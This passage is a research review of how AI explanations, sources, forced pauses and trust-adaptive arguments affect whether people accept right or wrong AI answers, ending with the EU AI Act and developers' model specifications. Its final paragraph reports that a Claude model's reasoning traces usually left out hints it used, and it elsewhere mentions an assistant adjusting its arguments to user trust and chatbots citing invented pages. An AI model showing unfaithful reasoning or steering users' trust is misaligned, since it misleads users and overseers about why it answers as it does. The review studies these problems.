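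These trials provide little evidence about wrong explanations. LearnLM made factual errors in only 0.1% of its messages, and human tutors supervised it. A pupil who uses a general chatbot at home has no tutor supervising it.

Novices may also gain less from explanations than expected. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) studied learners with little prior knowledge and found no evidence that adding a personalised explanation to a generic one improved learning. The paper suggests that novices may not know enough to follow an explanation, and may learn as much by comparing their answer with the correct one. Its tutor, which used questions to guide learners through their mistakes, helped them resolve 64% of their errors. If this is right, complete beginners cannot fully use a good explanation or recognise a bad one, and with a little more knowledge they can use good explanations before they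 can recognise bad ones.

### Children's trust in robots and chatbots

Young children decide which people to believe partly by who has been right before, and they seem to treat machines in a similar way. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) cites research by Danovitch and Alzahabi in which children trusted technological sources selectively. *A race to belief* (2025) cites an experiment in which children preferred a reliable robot to a reliable human. It also cites one in which younger children, but not older ones, trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot.

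Children can learn to distrust an AI that makes mistakes only if they notice the mistakes. A four-year-old can tell that a robot is wrong when it calls a ball a shoe, but a ten-year-old who asks a chatbot about a battle will not notice if it gives the wrong date.

Children may also rely on a machine they say they don't trust. *Does your robot know?* (2021) describes a pilot study in which a robot with a neutral face and a monotonous voice gave wrong answers. One child said they did not trust it, but also that "if the robot says so, it must be true". This is only one child, but adults' trust and reliance can also differ.

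*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) compared children's trust in chatbots they had built themselves with scores for how well they had designed them. Middle school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the designs justified. High school pupils' trust was more conditional and followed the design scores more closely. Age may not explain the difference, because the two groups also had different lessons and settings. Some children judged a chatbot by whether it did its job, without considering whether its answers were correct.

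### Losing the answer "I don't know"

AI advice makes people much less likely to decline to answer when they know too little to judge an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

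In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult an AI declined 6% and 3%. When no money depended on the answers, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so these figures measure how far people defer to an AI when it is wrong, not how much harm AI usually does. Stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly. Participants deferred a great deal, and since those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, the AI must have led some of them to give up correct answers, as Shaw and Nave also found.

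Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was bad, but participants did not know it was bad. Someone who usually gets correct answers from chatbots could reasonably expect another one, and in the first two experiments there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, reminders of these rules appeared with every question. People without AI declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time, which works out to an average loss of about half a cent per question. People with AI declined 8% of the time, were right 16% of the time and lost about 6 cents per question. Having money at stake did make people consult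 the AI less and answer more accurately, so they could still doubt it.

The AI gave brief answers, and the experiments did not vary whether it gave reasons, so the effect may come simply from having an answer available. The researchers also did not test what people remembered or learned afterwards.

There is still good reason to think the loss matters for learning. Someone who confidently accepts a wrong answer has no reason to look for the right one, as they would if they had recognized that they didn't know. In an interview with IBM Think, Capraro said he worries that children with constant access to answers may learn how to get them without learning what justifies them. His worry is not a finding, but it fits the food experiments, where people learned more when the AI left them with a question to answer.

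### Why some wrong beliefs last

People can correct a wrong belief if they find out when it has misled them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most experiments don't give participants that chance. They reanalysed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two was better alone. Only ten had a condition in which participants learned the right answers as they went along.

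When participants saw explanations but got no feedback on the right answers, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive but uncertain (*g* = 0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations they can rely on. But no study varied the feedback experimentally, and only 24 of the 370 results combined it with explanations, so something else about those studies could be responsible. Even when Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, explanations did not improve accuracy.

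Feedback on answers can also leave a wrong reason in place. Suppose a learner has picked up from an AI the rule that tall buildings are Art Deco, and the rule gives the wrong answer for 10% of the buildings they see. If they are told the right answer every time, the chance that they see 50 buildings without discovering an error is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they are told the answer for only one building in five, each building has a 2% chance of revealing an error, and the chance of discovering none in 50 buildings is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the rule happens to work in the learner's city, feedback there will never reveal that it is wrong.

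A learner may also notice a mistake and excuse it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a computer science student wrote that a program removed the items it actually kept, and an AI tutor accepted this description. The student noticed the mistake only after seeing the model answer, and decided that the AI had probably forgotten. Students in the study usually explained away or played down their tutors' mistakes, whether the tutor was an AI or a person. Excusing this mistake did little harm because the model answer had already corrected the student's belief.

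A correction works better if it also offers an alternative to the wrong belief. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. One report said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. Many people still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, but they did so less if the reports also gave another cause, such as arson. Contrastive explanations may work partly for this reason, because they give the reader a better answer and a reason to prefer it. Someone who thinks height identifies Art Deco may treat one tall glass office block as an exception. They are more likely to give up the rule if they also learn to look for stepped outlines and geometric ornament.

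## Ways of explaining that improve judgement

Feedback can correct a wrong belief, but it is better not to accept the wrong answer at all. Designers have tried making people think first, adding sources, presenting arguments for both sides and adjusting explanations to the user. Several of these remedies have reduced over-reliance in experiments, but so would anything that makes people suspicious of every answer. A remedy improves judgement only if it increases discrimination, the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

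### Making people think first

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested forced reflection in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in each, to reduce the carbohydrate while keeping the taste much the same. Some saw a simulated AI's recommendation and explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the recommendation or click to ask for it. The researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without thinking.

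People relied less on wrong recommendations with these steps than when an explanation was shown immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose a design based on customer ratings would probably reject the most effective ones.

Forced reflection helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed such thinking less were also more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers, so forced reflection may be least effective for people who tend to over-trust AI.

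Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's main result concerns wrong advice, so it does not show whether people became better judges or just harder to persuade. A later experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) comes closer to settling this. Participants answered science questions with a simulated AI, and whenever they had just reported very high trust in it, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its next answer before responding. The pause lowered the combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance and made people more accurate, so it did more than make them suspicious.

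When trust was low, the researchers tried another 10-second delay, this time before the answer, with a message that the AI was thinking. People's decisions did not improve. Extra time is probably useful only when people have some advice to think about. Another common suggestion is to have people commit to their own answer first, but this made little difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment.

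### Sources and visible contradictions

The evidence that links to sources improve judgement is stronger. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered them and was wrong half the time. Its answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links.

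| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already thought. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which improved the gap by 16.2 points. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. They raised acceptance of right answers somewhat more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

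This benefit is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, though this was higher than the 24.2% for those who had links and didn't open them. People who open a source may already doubt the answer, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Links also made people more confident, including when Theta was wrong. All the links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages. A chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages might gain the same credibility without giving readers a way to catch its errors.

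Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the AI is. In the table, adding one raises acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If those effects stayed the same, adding an explanation would help people make more correct decisions only when the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. An organisation that mainly wants its staff to catch errors might still prefer sources alone.

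Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

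That comparison cannot show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since none of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation. It also compares different questions. More strikingly, about seven in ten people gave an answer that contradicted the explanation they were shown.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help if contradictions were much more common in explanations of wrong answers, as they were in their study. But the researchers got those explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify wrong answers, and a model may contradict itself more often when it does that than when it makes its own mistakes.

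### Arguments for and against an answer

An AI can also deliberately give readers a reason for doubt by arguing against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve. The researchers recruited high school graduates and used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

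Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups and showed them answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full trace is visible. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided rationale defending the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the rationales and the two-sided arguments, so neither could be a record of how R1 had reached its answer.

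| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw the answer alone, so they were no more suspicious overall. Compared with that group, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

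Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided rationales persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. Their figures do not support the claim about traces. People who read a full trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted many more right ones. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as wide as in the two-sided group. Only the one-sided rationale raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about 4 points.

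The paper also claims that traces and one-sided rationales increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But the group without any explanation had the highest share, at 47.3%. The other four groups ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%.

None of these differences is reliable, including those that favour arguing both sides. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements, which chance could easily produce. Two-sided arguments are a promising format. The experiment found no harm from traces, but it was too small to rule harm out.

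Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided rationales, which a different model had written, and for only 56.5% of the traces. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, rated helpful | 89% | 84% |
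| Trace, rated unhelpful | 53% | 22% |
| Both sides, rated helpful | 73% | 45% |
| Both sides, rated unhelpful | 52% | 50% |

People accepted nearly every answer when they found its trace helpful, so they told right answers from wrong ones almost only when they found the trace unhelpful. A muddled trace may have been a useful warning. People shown two-sided arguments judged better when they found the arguments helpful, which is a healthier pattern. But both groups rated helpfulness after deciding, and some people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

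Arguing against a right answer can also do harm. Among people who said they knew the answer at once, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who read arguments for and against it. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, those who read both sides did better, by 64.0% to 47.4%. The first comparison is weak evidence because few people claimed to know the answer, but a fluent counterargument could plausibly unsettle someone who was right.

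A two-sided explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the case against an answer tends to be stronger when the answer is wrong. A language model that can defend almost any answer can probably attack almost any answer too. Better models might make two-sided explanations less useful by arguing equally well on both sides, or more useful by finding the real mistake more often.

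### Fitting the explanation to the user's trust

Arguments against an AI's answer may be most useful to people who trust the AI too much, and arguments for the answer to people who trust the AI too little. Srinivasan and Thomason built this idea into a simulated assistant. University graduates answered 30 school science questions each, and doctors diagnosed 30 written cases each. On every problem, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

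Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they handled the next problem. When they disagreed with the AI, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, the assistant defended its answer when trust was below 5 and gave reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers measured the result as the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, which is equivalent to the test used here. If people accept a share *h* of right advice and *f* of wrong advice, under-reliance is 1 − *h* and over-reliance is *f*, so the total is 1 − (*h* − *f*) and falls by the same amount as the gap *h* − *f* rises.

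With a real language model, LLaMA 3.1, the total at moments of low or high trust fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. The gap therefore rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points, and people's accuracy at those moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. With the simulated assistant, supporting explanations at low-trust moments reduced the total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task. The paper's headline figure of "up to 38%" is the top of that range, and the benefit across all decisions was smaller.

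Timing seemed to matter. People who saw supporting explanations on every problem did not improve in the same way, and doctors who saw them every time became less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these people saw so many misleading ones that they stopped trusting the explanations.

Part of the effect may have come from a forced pause, because participants who received a supporting explanation could not answer for 15 seconds. The comparison also covers only moments when people reported unusual levels of trust. The explanations could have changed when those moments occurred, so the two groups may have been facing different problems. With 20 or 30 people in each group, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

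This method would be hard to use outside an experiment because it relied on people reporting their trust in the assistant after every problem. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with what people reported. High trust is also not a mistake when an AI is nearly always right, and such an AI could mislead people by arguing against its own answers.

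A system that defends itself more when customers doubt it also raises an ethical problem, because a dishonest seller would want to use one. Srinivasan and Thomason reject that use and recommend telling people when an assistant is modelling their trust.

### Explaining only some answers

Khanna and colleagues propose withholding explanations that are likely to mislead. In one version of this policy, a medical AI explains its advice only when it is confident. In another, it explains only to less competent doctors. The researchers calculated the effects of both policies from their experiment with medical students, but did not test either one.

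They estimate that explaining only confident advice would raise accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything. But the 4.4-point figure covers only the 52% of cases in which the AI's advice would be explained. Averaged over all cases, the gain is about 2.3 points, which is less than the gain from explaining everything. Their estimate for less competent doctors has the same fault.

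The policy also depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong, and its confidence was a poor guide to this. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident and 73.4% of all cases. Withholding explanations based on confidence would remove them from right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

Even a much better measure of confidence might not justify withholding explanations. Suppose a system could divide its answers into two halves, one right 90% of the time and the other 56%. If explanations had the same effects as in the experiment, they would raise users' accuracy by about 5.2 points in the first half and 1.4 in the second. They would lower it only for answers that are right less than about 44% of the time, and a system that could identify those answers would do better to warn the user or not answer at all.

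Explaining only to inexperienced users might raise their average accuracy while leaving them poorly protected against the AI's mistakes. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations helped most when students were confident but often wrong, with a net gain of 9.9 points. These students had the most room to improve when the AI was right, but they would also struggle to notice a bad explanation. In Xu and colleagues' study, lay people, not physicians, lost most from wrong advice with a written rationale. Hospitals adopting this policy would also have to track each doctor's performance, which Khanna and colleagues accept would require changes to privacy rules.

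### Replacing explanation with testing

Some critics think explanations are the wrong tool for this job. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that developers should stop producing after-the-fact explanations to win users' trust, and that experts should test and certify AI systems. They still support models simple enough to understand directly, and accept that heatmaps and similar tools help developers find faults.

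The paper compares AI with paracetamol, which doctors prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown it was safe and effective. Patients don't need to understand the drug if they can trust the doctor and the doctor can trust the trials. For AI, it proposes standard tests in each field, panels of experts to review the results, and records that let others audit a system's performance. Experts would also verify a system's recommendations before other people relied on them.

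Afroogh and colleagues add an argument against explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the original. If the simple model matches the original exactly, the original was never too complicated to understand. If it doesn't, somebody must explain the difference with a third model, then a fourth, and so on. This argument goes too far, because people can measure the difference without explaining it. If a simple rule reproduces a lender's decisions in 97 of 100 new cases, a reader knows roughly how far to rely on the rule. The argument also doesn't apply to explanations that help people check an answer directly, such as a path through a maze.

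In a study of 457 clinicians by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because the biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without them. The explanations did not cause the drop, though they failed to prevent it.

Testing is still the best way to find out how often a system is right, which people need to know to decide how much to trust it. It can also show where a system fails, for instance with older patients or poor-quality scans, so that doctors know when to be careful. But every result carries the same certificate, so the certificate cannot identify the individual errors that remain. If a system is right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 patients will receive a wrong result.

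Expert verification would catch some of those errors. But an expert who works through every case from the beginning saves no time by using the AI, and one who only reads its answer and reasons faces the same problem as the people in these experiments. Verification therefore works best when checking the answer is quicker than doing the original task. A good explanation can make checking quicker, so explanation and expert verification compete less than the critics suggest.

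Explanations are also useful for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A person refused a loan may want to correct a mistake in the file, challenge the decision or find out what to change before applying again. A test showing that the lender's program is usually right doesn't help with any of these. Khanna and colleagues, who would let medical AI withhold explanations, accept that explanations help people audit decisions, detect bias and appeal.

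This argument makes faithfulness more important. If the program refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode but the letter gives a short employment history as the reason, the applicant will spend months improving the wrong thing. A lender that cannot get a faithful explanation from its program may be unable to give applicants the explanation it owes them, however well the program performs in tests.

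### What the EU AI Act assumes

European law relies on both explanation and oversight. Most of the duties in the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where relevant, include information that helps explain its output.

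Article 13 of the Act does not require a written rationale beside every recommendation, and a developer could meet much of it with good documentation. Khanna and colleagues describe the Act as a mandate for universal explanations, but their experiment tests only one way to apply it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. For most systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the Act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

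These articles assume that people can catch a system's errors if they have the right information and know that they might rely on the system too much. The experiments give this limited support. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study knew that the AI could be wrong but still followed many of its mistakes, and Liao and Sundar's warning icon did not reduce trust. Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. Khanna and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for randomised trials showing that explanations improve decisions. Such trials could report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

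Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This suits the loan applicant's need better than the doctor's, because the explanation comes after the decision and is meant to let the person respond.

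Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, which include Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is less clear how much effect it can have before the other duties apply, because it covers only decisions that involve high-risk systems.

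### What developers ask of their models

Most people who ask a chatbot a question are not using a high-risk system, so the developer's own rules matter more to them. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Versions from 2024 and 2025 rank the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the same document, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty where it would affect what the user does, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences.

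This ranking favours discrimination, because a model that hedged every answer would do better on its wrong answers but worse on its right ones.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. It considers reliance on the models acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but a person who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help. Anthropic also asks that the reasoning a model shows reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour.

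A model can fall short of the aims in these documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces usually left out the hints in Anthropic's own test, although that model is older than the constitution. Outsiders can test the rule about confidence more easily, by asking a model several hundred questions with known answers and comparing how often it hedges when it is right and when it is wrong.
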